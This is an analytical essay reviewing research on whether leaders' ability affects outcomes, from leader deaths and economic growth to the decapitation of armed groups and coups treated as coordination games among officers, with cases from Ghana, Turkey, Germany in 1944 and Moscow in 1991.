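China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and by 5.9% a year after his death. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* points out that this one example could be a coincidence. To look for a general pattern, Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. They found 57 such deaths in countries with usable growth figures. The economy has little influence on when a leader has a heart attack or a plane crash, so chance largely decides when the leadership changes.

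Jones and Olken could not say in advance which leaders were good. Instead they asked whether growth changed more than usual, in either direction, when a leader died. Suppose growth in a country varies from year to year with variance *σ*², and a leader one standard deviation better than average adds *θ* percentage points to it. Compare average growth in the *T* years before a death with average growth in the *T* years after. The variance of the difference is:

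2*σ*²/*T* + 2*θ*²(1 − *ρ*)

The first part is ordinary luck. The second part exists only if leaders matter, and its size also depends on *ρ*, the correlation between the quality of one leader and the next. If every leader were just as good as the last, *ρ* would be 1 and the second part would be zero, however much leaders mattered.

The changes in growth were larger than luck would explain. Jones and Olken estimate *θ* at 1.5 percentage points a year, assuming that successive leaders don't resemble each other. Any resemblance would make the true figure higher. An extra 1.5 points of growth a year would make an economy about 16% larger after ten years than it would otherwise be.

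They found the effect in autocracies but not in democracies, and it was especially large where an autocrat had no party or legislature to contest his rule. But the democratic sample contained only 22 deaths, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. They also found no unusual change in wars when leaders died, but wars are rare enough that the study might have missed such a change.

The 1.5 points include the effects of every difference between leaders, including their aims. Mao's successors may have been better economic managers, but they also wanted different things. The figure is also only a typical size, and *Leader Value Added* objects that we can learn little about how much any particular leader contributed from the fact that leaders matter in general.

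Whether an assassination attempt succeeds also depends a lot on luck. In November 1939 a bomb exploded in a Munich beer hall 13 minutes after Adolf Hitler had left. Countries where somebody tries to kill the leader are not typical, so Jones and Olken (2009), in *Hit or Miss?*, compared attempts that killed a national leader with attempts that failed, using cases from 1875 to 2004.

After an assassination attempt on an autocrat, a country was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the following year if the autocrat died than if he survived, and on average these moves lasted. The gap could arise because a death opens up the regime, because a narrow escape makes the survivor harsher, or both.

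This is good evidence that autocracies depend on the person at the top, but weaker evidence that they depend on that person's skill. Any autocrat's death leaves a vacancy that rivals may fight over, even if he was mediocre and others obeyed him because of his office.

### Separating leadership from luck

Studies of leaders' natural deaths face the same difficulty. A sudden death may disrupt a government for a year or two, even if the old and new leaders are equally good. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, cite evidence that growth falls by an average of 0.2 percentage points a year in the five years after an unexpected change of leader. If such changes only replaced one randomly chosen leader with another, the gains and losses should roughly cancel out.

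Berry and Fowler devised a test that uses every leader, not just those who died. Suppose a country grows by 4%, 4% and 1% in three successive years, with leader A in office for the first two and leader B for the third. Growth matches who was in charge perfectly. If we pretend that B served first and A served the last two years, A's term contains one good year and one bad one, and the match is much worse. In a single country this could easily be chance, so Berry and Fowler use many countries, shuffling the order of leaders within each one while keeping the length of every term. If the true order fits growth better than nearly all the shuffled ones, leaders probably matter.

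The shuffling is necessary because leaders can appear to explain much of the variation in an outcome even when they have no effect on it. When Berry and Fowler assigned American mayors to random periods, the mayors still appeared to account for 61% of the variation in local employment. This happens because booms and slumps last several years, so any block of years tends to look good or bad as a whole.

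The table gives some of the results. Fit is the share of variation that appears to be explained by who was in office. The last column is the chance of a fit at least that high if leaders made no difference.

| Leaders and outcome | Fit, true order | Average fit, shuffled | Chance if leaders don't matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| National leaders, economic growth | 27.5% | 24.4% | 0.3% |
| Countries always autocratic | 17.6% | 14.9% | 5.3% |
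| Countries that changed type | 27.8% | 24.0% | 0.6% |
| Countries always democratic | 38.9% | 39.1% | 50.6% |
| US governors, property crime | 18.2% | 16.6% | 3.8% |
| US mayors, property crime | 15.9% | 16.4% | 71.8% |

Berry and Fowler estimate from the gap in the first row that differences between leaders account for 24% of the variation in growth within countries. They estimate that a leader one standard deviation above average raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, almost exactly what Jones and Olken found.

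The 24% is based on standard deviations, whereas shares of variation usually refer to variance, which is the standard deviation squared. In the simulations used to convert gaps in fit into shares, leader effects one-ninth as large as the random noise count as a tenth of the variation. On that scale, 24% corresponds to only about 9% of the variance. The benefit of a better leader is then closer to 1.8 points than 1.5, which still roughly agrees with Jones and Olken.

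Berry and Fowler's method could overstate how much leaders matter if voters remove them after bad years, because terms in office would then correlate with growth even if leaders had no effect on it. They checked this and found that growth had only a slight influence on when national leaders left office, too little to distort the results much.

They found no leader effects in countries that had always been democratic, as the table shows, although an earlier analysis they discuss had found effects at least as large in democracies as in autocracies. As an explanation other than restraint, they suggest that elections may reject the worst candidates, so that the people who reach office are much alike. In that case, replacing a prime minister with a random citizen could still be disastrous.

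The European monarchs help to decide between these explanations because no electorate screened them, and inbreeding made some of them incapable whether or not they had a parliament. If ability still made little difference where parliaments were strong, then the parliaments must have restrained the monarchs, at least in those few reigns.

Berry and Fowler's other results suggest that leaders need direct control over an outcome, as well as freedom from interference, for their ability to affect it. Governors seemed to affect state revenue, federal aid and property crime, but not income or employment. Berry and Fowler found little evidence that chief executives affect how their firms perform. The largest effects were among sports coaches, even though owners can dismiss them at almost any time. Coaches directly control tactics and training, which do a lot to decide matches, while a mayor has far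 less control over a city's employment.

### Armed groups that lose their leaders

Leaders of insurgent and terrorist groups resemble plotters more than kings or coaches do, because they must hold an illegal organisation together while a government hunts them. Three well-known studies of what happens when such a group loses its leader reach different conclusions.

Jordan (2009), in *When Heads Roll*, examined 298 cases between 1945 and 2004 in which a group's leader was killed or captured. She found that these groups were no more likely to collapse than others, and that large, old and religious groups were especially resilient. Johnston (2012), in *Does Decapitation Work?*, compared successful attempts to kill or capture insurgent leaders with failed ones. Violence was more likely to fall, and governments were more likely to win, after successful attempts. Price (2012), in *Targeting Top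 Terrorists*, followed 207 terrorist groups and found that losing a leader shortened a group's life. The effect was strongest for young groups and weakened as groups aged, perhaps to nothing.

The studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. Jordan looked at whether a group was inactive for the two years after losing its leader, Price looked at how long the group survived, and Johnston looked at how the war went. Which groups they compare probably matters more. Governments try hardest to catch the leaders of formidable groups, and this can hide how much losing a leader harms a group.

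Suppose losing a leader raises the chance of collapse from 10% to 20% in strong groups and from 40% to 50% in weak ones. If 80 of every 100 groups that lose a leader are strong, 26 of those 100 will collapse. If only 20 of every 100 groups that keep their leader are strong, 34 of those 100 will collapse. Groups that lost their leaders would look safer because more of them were strong, even though losing a leader raised every group's chance of collapse.

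Johnston's comparison deals with this better, because a government had gone after the leader in every case. But whether it succeeded was still not pure chance, since a government competent enough to find a leader may also be better at the rest of the war. Jordan and Price largely agree about old groups, which can replace a leader more easily because they have had time to train deputies and set rules for succession.

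This evidence measures the gap between the leader and the successor, together with the confusion of the handover, so it doesn't measure the leader's skill directly. If a brilliant commander had an equally brilliant deputy, the commander would seem not to matter.

### From ruling to seizing power

All these leaders already held their positions when the researchers began to measure what they did. The studies of kings are therefore especially useful for judging what ability adds to a position, since all the kings held power but only some could use it well. The studies don't show what the same ability would achieve for someone with no office, troops or followers.

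The outcomes also differ in how closely they resemble a seizure of power. Economic growth is the least similar, because nobody has to be defeated for an economy to grow. Taking territory from a neighbour and keeping an illegal organisation alive are closer, because both require overcoming people who resist. The finding that abler monarchs gained land therefore gives some support to the view that skill matters in seizing power. That support is limited because a king could usually rely on his army to march when ordered, whereas a plotter can't be sure that anyone will obey.

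The most consistent finding is that a leader's ability matters most where nothing constrains the leader. This holds for monarchs without strong parliaments, and it is consistent with the larger effects of individual leaders in autocracies. For seizures of power, it suggests that an able person who already commands the army or the government is more dangerous than an equally able outsider, who faces every constraint in full.

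A parliament could constrain a king, however, only while people respected its authority, and those who seize power set out to break such constraints. In 1629 Charles I dissolved Parliament and began to govern without one, and England's score on Ottinger and Voigtländer's scale of constraints on rulers fell from 5 to 1. Ottinger and Voigtländer classify each ruler by the constraints in place before the reign began, so their results can't show whether abler kings were also better at removing those constraints.

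## Does a coup depend on the plotters' position or on their ability?

Officers who already belong to the political elite succeed in about three-quarters of the coups they lead, while other officers succeed in fewer than a third. This is strong evidence that position matters, but it doesn't show why. Elite plotters may be more capable, or better at choosing when to act. Or they may win because other officers expect them to, as the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues. His theory starts from the problem plotters face in getting soldiers to obey.

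### A battle, a vote or a guess about others

The strategist Edward Luttwak, who published a handbook on coups in 1968, treats them much like battles. According to Orbach, Luttwak stresses secrecy, speed, good intelligence and tactical sense, and assumes that the more competent side is likely to win. Singh objects that both sides in a coup want to rule the country intact, so they are reluctant to use much force, and the losing side usually surrenders or flees.

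Luttwak also saw that coups depend on who is in a position to launch one. *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (Anderson, 2016) quotes his complaint that coups are unpredictable because nobody can account scientifically for the ambitions of "a few strategically well placed individuals".

Other writers treat a coup as a vote among officers. Each officer backs the side he agrees with, and the plotters win if they persuade enough of the undecided. A historian described the July 1944 plot against Hitler to Orbach this way. But most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took. They said they had backed the likely winner, out of self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers.

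We should be a little cautious about this testimony. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh recalls plotters who convinced him that they had acted because an elected leader was becoming less democratic. He later learned that they had started plotting years earlier, when the situation was very different. Officers may be just as unreliable about why they joined a coup, though Singh also interviewed other people who knew them.

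In Singh's own theory, a coup is a coordination game in which officers try to guess which side the others will join. They want to be on the winning side, and they also fear dragging the country into a civil war. Singh says officers often have the Spanish Civil War in mind, because it grew out of a coup that neither side won outright.

### Two colonels

Imagine that a coup has begun and two colonels have yet to choose a side. The first would like the plotters to win, and the second prefers the government. Both think the worst outcome is for their regiments to fight each other. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to the first colonel, and the second number is its value to the second.

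| | Second colonel backs the plot | Second colonel backs the government |
|---|---|---|
| First colonel backs the plot | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| First colonel backs the government | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If both colonels back the plot, neither can do better by switching sides alone. The same is true if both back the government. Game theorists call each of these outcomes an equilibrium. The colonels' preferences don't determine which one they reach, so it depends on what each expects the other to do.

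Let *q* be the probability, as the second colonel sees it, that the first will back the plot. Joining the plot is worth 2*q* to the second colonel on average, and staying loyal is worth 3(1 − *q*). He does better by joining if *q* is above 60%, even though he wants the government to survive. The first colonel, who favors the plot, does better by joining if he is only slightly more than 40% sure that the second will join.

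Plotters can therefore bring about success by making it look certain. Suppose they seize the national radio station and falsely announce that the whole army is with them. If the announcement raises *q* from 50% to 70%, the second colonel joins. The first colonel expects this and joins too, which makes the announcement true. According to Sutton's (2016) review of Singh's book *Seizing Power*, Singh calls this "making a fact".

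The second colonel may know that the plotters' announcement is a lie and still join, because he thinks the first colonel believes it. A public broadcast helps the plotters because each listener knows that the others are listening. In On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh contrasts this with Twitter, which he says spreads information well but privately.

All this assumes that both colonels would rather be on the same side than fight. Suppose instead that the second colonel commands a presidential guard that the plotters would probably disband. If a victory for the plot is worth −1 to him instead of 2, he will back the government whatever the first colonel does. The first colonel knows this, so he backs the government too. That is now the only equilibrium, and a broadcast can't change it unless it also changes what the guard expects to lose.

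Some evidence suggests that real coups fail this way. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* describes Erica De Bruin's study of 16 coup attempts, 12 of which failed. She found that fear of what the new regime would do to rival forces, and the threat that those forces would resist, mattered much more often than difficulties in coordinating. Counterbalancing can therefore defeat even a plotter who is very good at managing expectations.

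### When expectations can change the result

Armies have many more than two officers, and some governments would fall or survive regardless of what their officers believed. Baker and colleagues represent a government's strength by *θ*, the share of potential participants who must join for a coup to succeed. If *θ* is zero or less, success is inevitable. If *θ* is above 1, the coup fails even if everyone joins. Officers' expectations can change the result only when *θ* is between these limits.

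They may not change it even there. In one version of the theory, each officer has his own slightly inaccurate estimate of *θ*. An officer on the point of joining doesn't know whether most of the others are more hopeful than he is or less. In the simplest case, he treats every level of participation from 0% to 100% as equally likely, so the chance that enough people join is 1 − *θ*. If he would gain *G* from joining a successful coup and lose *L* from joining a failed one, he joins when (1 − *θ*)*G* is greater than *θL*. That is the same as:

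*θ* < *G* / (*G* + *L*)

If gains and losses are equal, the coup succeeds when it needs fewer than half of the potential participants. If losses are three times gains, it succeeds only when it needs fewer than a quarter. Each government now has only one possible outcome, and a plotter can't change it by talking unless he also changes the government's strength or what people stand to gain or lose.

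This result holds only if officers' private estimates are precise compared with the information they all share. A convincing broadcast adds to the shared information and can make both outcomes possible again. People also don't follow the theory closely in laboratory games. Baker and colleagues cite one set of experiments that gave it only limited support and another in which players seemed to reason only a few steps ahead about one another. It would therefore be rash to conclude from the mathematics that managing expectations is useless.

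A country's past also affects what officers expect. *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* argues that when a regime has survived earlier attempts, every officer knows it is relatively strong. Officers may then stay loyal no matter how unhappy they become, because each expects nobody else to rebel. Singh describes the opposite pattern in countries where the last coup succeeded, with officers finding it easier to believe that the next one will too.

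### Singh's evidence

Singh's *Seizing Power* draws on 471 coup attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. He counted an attempt as successful if it displaced the government for at least a week and the new government was substantively different.

The interviews covered ten attempts in Ghana. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are military coups based on popular opinion?* (2016), Singh says that the plotters thought very little about how the public would react and were mostly convinced that their cause was just and that people would support it. He concludes that what happens in a coup is almost entirely internal to the military.

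Singh examines seven of the Ghanaian attempts in detail and groups them by the level of the army from which they came.

| Level | Typical leaders | Attempts in Ghana |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Generals | 1975, 1978 |
| Middle | Majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels | 1967, 1972 |
| Bottom | Enlisted men and officers up to captain | May 1979, June 1979, 1981 |

Generals can send orders down the chain of command, sometimes without telling their subordinates what the orders are for. Officers in the middle directly command the fighting units. Plotters at the bottom have neither advantage, so they depend most on surprise and on making others think they have already won.

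The two attempts in 1979 ended differently, although the leader's rank and ability hadn't changed. In May, Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings led a revolt that failed, and the government put him on trial. Less than three weeks after the revolt, soldiers freed him and overthrew the military government, and he became head of state. The trial had made him famous, and his supporters now had reason to think that others would join them. This fits Singh's theory, though a single pair of attempts can't rule out luck.

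The 1967 attempt supports Singh's argument less well. Singh says it nearly succeeded because the plotters controlled what people heard and created a "fog of coup" that discouraged senior officers from resisting. But Beth Rabinowitz, a political scientist who reviewed the book in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, points out that it collapsed when loyal middle-ranking officers confronted and arrested the plotters. She takes this as a case of loyalty defeating good messaging. She also asks why Singh includes 1975, when Ghana's military ruler purged officers and concentrated power in his own hands. Most researchers would not call that a coup, and it does little to test a theory about how officers choose sides.

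In the worldwide data, Singh finds that coups are more likely to succeed when their leaders hold higher rank. He argues that generals have the connections and influence to control what other officers hear, and that they are more convincing in public. Singh told On the Media that if a general goes on television and says he is taking charge, people will assume he believes he can succeed.

Sutton notes that the statistical case for the theory rests on just two patterns, the effects of rank and of earlier coups, and that both could have other causes. Rabinowitz similarly argues that officers might blame earlier failed coups on the plotters' incompetence and still follow a new leader they respect.

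### An odds ratio of eight

Albrecht and colleagues classify coup plotters by position rather than rank. Their elite officers are defence ministers, chiefs of staff, heads of major branches or units of the armed forces, and members of a ruling junta. They call all other plotters combat officers, including generals with no political role.

A plotter's military rank does not always match his political position. In Egypt in 1952, Colonel Gamal Abdel Nasser led a group of officers from outside the political elite. Albrecht and colleagues class this as a combat officer coup, even though the group included General Muhammad Naguib. Nasser was still a colonel when he pushed Naguib aside in 1954, but he now belonged to the ruling junta, so they class the second attempt as an elite coup. Such cases are common. According to De Bruin's data, 49 of the coups they attribute to combat officers had a general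 among the plotters, and 40 of their elite coups had none.

*Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2023) finds that high-ranking officers are the largest group among the leaders of 474 coups, whereas Albrecht and colleagues attribute 60% of attempts to officers outside the elite. Both findings can be true because a general without political power is high-ranking but outside the elite.

Albrecht and colleagues report the following success rates. The numbers of successes follow from the rates.

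| Plotters | Attempts | Successes | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite officers | 191 | 146 | 76.4% | 3.24 |
| Combat officers | 286 | 83 | 29.0% | 0.41 |

The odds ratio is about 8 (3.24 divided by 0.41), although elite officers were only about 2.6 times as likely to succeed. If the true odds ratio were 8, chance could plausibly produce a ratio anywhere from 5 to 12 with this many attempts, but it could not plausibly explain the whole gap.

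Skill could have an effect of this size, but only if ability separated winners from losers very sharply. If someone could measure the plotters' ability and divide the 477 attempts into an abler half and a less able half, the abler half would have to succeed about 72% of the time and the less able half about 24% to produce an odds ratio of 8.

### Moscow, August 1991

The 1991 attempt to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev is the best-known case of plotters in powerful positions who failed. The plotters included the Soviet vice-president, prime minister, defence minister, interior minister and head of the KGB, the security service. On 18 August they isolated Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea, and the next morning they announced a state of emergency and sent tanks into Moscow.

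The plotters did not arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic. He reached the Russian parliament building, climbed onto a tank and denounced the coup as illegal. The plotters controlled state television, but that evening its main news programme showed him doing it.

Yeltsin's side then began the campaign that unnerved the plotters. According to Orbach's account of Singh's analysis, much of it was misinformation that portrayed the plotters as decrepit old men whose own soldiers were deserting them. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would not obey an order to attack the parliament, and the coup collapsed soon after they called off the attack.

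Singh's theory explains the failure of the August 1991 Soviet coup much better than the view of coups as battles does. The plotters still had far more soldiers than Yeltsin when they gave up, but they had lost confidence that those soldiers would act together on their orders, which is enough to lose a coordination game.

It is less clear how much of the result was due to Yeltsin's skill. The plotters never gave the final order, so we don't know whether their troops would have obeyed it. If most would have refused to fire on civilians, the plotters judged the situation correctly, and Yeltsin's campaign only helped to reveal divisions that had already weakened the army. Persuasion deserves more of the credit if most would have obeyed, because his side then talked a stronger opponent into surrendering.

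Elite plotters failed in 45 of the 191 attempts they led, so the Soviet failure was not a rare exception. It is good evidence that a high position isn't enough for a coup to succeed, but it barely changes the estimate of elite officers' average advantage.

### Firepower, talent or timing?

Several things other than expectations could produce that advantage. Sutton suggests, for example, that senior officers may succeed simply because they command more soldiers and weapons. The September 2021 coup in Guinea fits this explanation. *The Myth of the Coup Contagion* (Singh 2022) describes how Colonel Mamady Doumbouya, the special forces commander, and his men left a training course run by American soldiers. They drove four hours to the capital, fought their way into the presidential palace and captured the president.

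Elsewhere, firepower seems to matter less. The Soviet plotters had plenty of it but failed, and Capozza argues that success rates are highest for the plotters who have the least. Singh adds that strong plotters tend to carry out quick and almost bloodless coups, while weak ones have to compensate with violence. The lack of bloodshed doesn't prove that firepower is unimportant, though, because people also tend not to fight when the other side has overwhelming force.

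Talent could also explain some of the gap, because able officers may be more likely to reach high positions, but the difference in talent would have to be very large to explain all of it. If each standard deviation of ability doubled the odds of success, elite plotters would have to be about three standard deviations abler than other plotters on average. A randomly chosen elite plotter would then be abler than a randomly chosen plotter from the other group about 98 times in 100. Even if each standard deviation tripled the odds, the figure would be about 91 in 100.

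Armies don't select for ability anywhere near that well. Albrecht and colleagues note that politics influences promotion in many armies and some have promoted large numbers of officers to senior ranks. Talent probably explains part of the gap, but not most of it.

Nasser's career shows another way that position can mask the effect of skill. In 1952 he had no high office, but his group had recruited a respected general. By 1954 he had a seat in the junta because the first coup had succeeded. A comparison that starts with the 1954 coup would attribute to his position an advantage he had earlier won through skill, luck or both. Colonel Assimi Goïta of Mali similarly seized power in 2020 and again in 2021, the second time from inside the government.

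Timing is harder to rule out. If plotters act as soon as a coup is worth the risk, their chance of success is *L* / (*G* + *L*), as the earlier calculation showed, so their odds of success are *L* / *G*. If this ratio of loss to gain were eight times as high for elite officers as for others, the odds ratio would be 8 even if position gave them no help during the coup. A defence minister already has a share of power, so he may have little to gain and a lot to lose, and he might wait for a safer moment than an ambitious captain would. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) also argue that elite and lower-ranking officers differ in incentives and opportunities as well as capacities.

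For timing to explain everything, elite officers would have to stand to lose about 3.2 times what they could gain, and combat officers only about 0.4 times. The second figure seems too low for people who may be executed if they fail, unless they care very little about the danger. They may also overestimate their chances, in which case part of the gap would reflect poor judgement rather than a lack of position.

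The number of attempts is better evidence that position itself helps. Elite officers led 40% of them, although any country has far fewer defence ministers and chiefs of staff than captains, majors and colonels. Elite officers probably get good opportunities more often, because they know the government's defences, control appointments and can talk to other commanders without arousing suspicion. If they had no such advantage and also insisted on safer odds, they would rarely find a moment good enough to act.

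### Beyond Ghana

Orbach objects that Singh's evidence is too narrow. Seven of his eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and his statistics begin in 1950, which leaves out the many coups in Europe, China and Japan between the world wars. Orbach wonders whether Singh's conclusions reflect African conditions rather than coups in general.

The regional figures from Albrecht and colleagues allow a rough check. If elite officers succeeded 76.4% of the time and combat officers 29% in every region, we could predict each region's number of successes from its mix of plotters alone.

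| Region | Attempts | Led by combat officers | Successes predicted | Actual successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 181 | 119 | 82 | 83 |
| Americas | 142 | 82 | 70 | 71 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 77 | 48 | 36 | 36 |
| Asia | 62 | 28 | 34 | 35 |
| Europe | 15 | 9 | 7 | 4 |

Outside Europe, which had few attempts, every regional prediction is within one of the actual number. Some of that accuracy must be luck, and the regional totals don't show which plotters succeeded. But we would expect a close match if position mattered about as much in Asia and Latin America as in Africa.

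This check can't cover the years before 1950, when Orbach's main example took place. In the early 1930s the Cherry Blossom Society, a group of middle-ranking Japanese officers, twice planned to seize power. One plan was to massacre the country's political leaders with naval bombers and poison gas. Both times the plotters backed down when they realised that senior generals would not support them or were about to resist.

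The rebels who occupied central Tokyo in February 1936 were mostly lieutenants and captains. After the first killings they became timid and almost paralysed whenever they met senior officers. Their sympathisers among the generals withdrew support once the coup stalled, and the rebel soldiers deserted on the third and fourth days. Neither side wanted a civil war, and the rebels didn't fight to the end even though they could expect execution. So far, this is what Singh would predict.

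But the emperor's order to put down the revolt turned the army against the plotters. Orbach argues that this contradicts Singh's conclusions that ideology doesn't matter in a coup and that civilians have little influence on one. The emperor and his courtiers were able to decide the outcome because of what officers believed about the throne.

Orbach is right about ideology, but the case doesn't refute the coordination theory. An officer who privately doubted that the emperor was divine would still have expected nearly everyone else to obey the emperor. Once he heard the order, he would have seen almost no chance that others would back the rebels, and so no point in joining them. Shared beliefs can therefore determine what officers expect of one another, even officers who don't hold those beliefs.

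Singh gives a similar example from Spain, where King Juan Carlos appeared on television in 1981 in military uniform, wearing all his medals, and opposed a coup that was under way. Singh says the broadcast defeated it. The king's position gave the message its force, and the uniform reminded officers of that position.

For the same reason, Anderson argues that game theory has to start from a country's history. Officers can easily imagine their colleagues going along with another coup where bloodless coups are routine, but if people regard a coup as an outrage, a plotter has to overcome a strong expectation that the army will stay loyal. Anderson's example of an outrage is Chile in 1973, yet that coup succeeded. The commanders of the army, navy and air force led it together, so lower-ranking officers had little reason to wonder which side their colleagues would choose.

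## Do better planning, training and discipline make coups succeed?

Competence probably helps plotters, but it is hard to measure separately from their rank and the defences they face. Some of the best statistical evidence is about how often coups are attempted, not how often they succeed. Countries whose officers trained with the American armed forces had about twice as many coup attempts. Historians have traced several famous failures to bad planning, but they look harder for mistakes when a coup fails than when it succeeds, so these cases can make planning seem more important than it is.

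### Four attempts in Turkey

Officers acting outside the chain of command have tried to seize power in Turkey four times since 1960, and succeeded once. Aslan (2020) compares the four attempts in *What makes coups outside the chain of command in Turkey succeed* and concludes that they support the view that a coup is a coordination game.

Luck could explain why only one of the four Turkish attempts succeeded. *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup of 15-16 July* (Hale, 2018) reports that Singh put the worldwide success rate of coups by majors and colonels at just over 40%. If each Turkish attempt had a 40% chance, there would be one success or none almost half the time. Finding out whether anything besides luck mattered requires looking at the details of the attempts.

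| Attempt | Who took part | Head of government | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1960 | 40 to 50 officers, joined late by four generals | Captured the same day | Success |
| February 1962 | Colonel Talat Aydemir and key units in Ankara | Free | Aydemir backed down |
| May 1963 | Aydemir, about 200 former officers and 300 cadets | Free | Failure |
| July 2016 | Parts of every service, including many generals | Free | Failure |

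The Turkish plotters succeeded in 1960 although the chief of the general staff was loyal to the prime minister, Adnan Menderes. In a few hours before dawn, they took the main buildings in Ankara, arrested the chief of staff and announced their victory on the country's only radio station. Menderes had millions of supporters, but most lived in villages and he had no way to call them into the streets.

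Aydemir led the next two attempts, so his ability was presumably much the same each time. In 1962 he seemed close to capturing the presidential complex, but the army's leadership and the prime minister, İsmet İnönü, stood firm, and he gave up to avoid a civil war. He lost his command. Time's *Turkey Insurrection II* describes his second attempt, in 1963, when he and a group of cadets and other dismissed officers stormed the Ankara radio station and declared that they were taking over. Eryaman's *An Example of the Role of Mass Media During Coup Attempt* finds that radio messages from Turkey's leaders, saying the government was in control, weakened the plotters. Aydemir had more experience in 1963 but far fewer troops, and he came less close to succeeding.

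The defenders' ability mattered too. Esen, in *Civil Military Relations in Turkey*, credits İnönü with political manoeuvres that helped him put down both attempts. A failed coup is therefore weak evidence that the plotter lacked skill, since a skilled plotter may lose to a skilled prime minister.

### What went wrong in 2016

The plotters of Turkey's 2016 coup attempt had fighter jets, attack helicopters and a large network. Prosecutors later charged 99 of the country's 356 generals and admirals, though some may have been innocent. The government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a preacher living in the United States. Gülen denied any involvement.

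The plotters of Turkey's 2016 coup attempt made serious mistakes. They assumed that the chief of the general staff, Hulusi Akar, would lead them, but he refused even after they kidnapped him. Their television announcement did not name a leader. The squad they sent to seize President Erdoğan reached his hotel about an hour and a half after he had left.

The plotters were also unlucky, or at least vulnerable to a leak. On the afternoon of the coup, an army pilot told the intelligence service what he knew. After one of the plotters saw the service's director visiting Akar, they moved the start from early the next morning to that evening, when the streets were full of people who could resist. SETA's *July 15 Revisited* reports that the change caused panic and broke up their chain of command.

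Hale blames the failure mainly on these mistakes. He notes that the government had taken few precautions and had not built up a rival force to balance the army. But he also thinks that even more competent plotters would find it very difficult to carry out a coup in modern Turkey without the top commanders. Istanbul had grown from about 1.5 million people to nearly 15 million since 1960, and private television and mobile phones let Erdoğan reach his supporters. In SETA's account, the writer Koçak similarly argues that the plotters' lack of support in society mattered more than their disorganisation.

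Hale's two judgements are compatible. The mistakes were enough to make the attempt fail, but it might have failed even without them. Esen and Gumuscu (2017) add that nobody can know how the same coup would have gone if more senior officers had led it.

Some of the apparent incompetence may also have come from a lack of time. A council that decided on promotions and dismissals was due to meet in early August, and as many as 130 generals were on the list to be removed. One accused brigadier-general left his wife a letter saying "we had to launch the coup" because the council would otherwise have finished them. Plotters this desperate may act on a worse plan, and at worse odds, than they would otherwise accept.

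### Berlin, July 1944

The German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler on 20 July 1944 had more time to prepare and better positions than Aydemir. The Deutsches Historisches Museum traces their opportunity to 1940, when Friedrich Olbricht, an opponent of the regime, became head of an army office in Berlin with access to troops inside Germany. His office later drew up Valkyrie, a plan for mobilising reserves quickly, and he extended it to cover unrest at home. The plotters meant to use this plan to take over the state. Heinemann's *Operation "Valkyrie"* (2021) stresses that killing Hitler was only meant to be the first stage of a full military coup.

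Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg carried two bombs to Hitler's headquarters but had time to arm only one. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, somebody then happened to move the briefcase behind the table's heavy support, and Hitler survived the explosion.

The coup might still have had a chance. DW describes delays, breakdowns and poor planning in Berlin, where some of those involved did nothing or changed sides. Orbach emphasises the failure to take the radio stations. Early in the afternoon, many officers believed the plotters' claim that the whole army had joined them. But after the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, announced that Hitler was alive, even supporters began to desert.

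The bomb was so important because of conditions in the army. Orbach writes that both sides thought German soldiers would not follow the plotters while Hitler lived, however badly the war was going. The historian Wolfgang Benz, quoted by DW, thinks the lack of a famous commander such as Erwin Rommel mattered most. The plotters' positions let them send orders, but they had no leader whose name might have persuaded the army to obey.

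The plan's quality is therefore hard to judge. The position of the briefcase did not affect how good the plan was, but if the bomb had killed Hitler, historians might now praise the use of Valkyrie and treat the delays as minor.

### Does capturing the leader decide a coup?

In the coup attempts in Turkey in 2016 and Germany in 1944, the ruler avoided capture and his side could tell the country he was free. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews 2025) tests whether capturing the ruler generally affects a coup's outcome.

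Matthews took 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 from Powell and Thyne's list and used news reports, biographies and histories to find out what happened to each leader. A leader counted as captured if the plotters held him at any point, even if he later escaped or they killed him. A leader they only surrounded did not count. Matthews then compared the outcomes, adjusting for factors such as whether a general led the coup, the size and funding of the army, and the state of the economy.

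For an otherwise typical attempt, the predicted chance of success was 84% if the plotters captured the leader and 25% if they did not. The odds ratio is about 16.

Capture plausibly has a large effect. It silences the person best able to organise resistance and makes other officers think the government has already lost. In Mali in 2020, soldiers seized President Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta and made him announce his resignation on television. But part of the gap must exist because success sometimes leads to capture. Palace guards may give up once a coup has clearly succeeded, which lets the plotters capture the president. Matthews's definition doesn't separate that case from a capture in the first hour.

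Capturing the leader requires planning and good information, but it also depends on who is guarding him, so it is an imperfect measure of skill. Matthews finds that plotters had a 56% chance of capturing a leader who had no presidential guard, and 28% if he had one. Even for coups led by generals, a guard reduced the chance from 69% to 39%.

Two of Matthews's cases show how a strong defence can matter more than a good plan. In Saigon in November 1960, rebel officers seized the broadcasting stations, the army headquarters and the airport, but President Ngo Dinh Diem's guard held the palace until two loyal divisions arrived. In Dhaka in August 1975, Sheikh Mujibur Rahman had a militia of 30,000 to balance the army but no guard at his house. Two battalions under junior officers broke in and killed him within hours, while other rebels kept the militia in its bases. Matthews chose these cases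 to illustrate the argument, so they can't show how often a guard decides the outcome.

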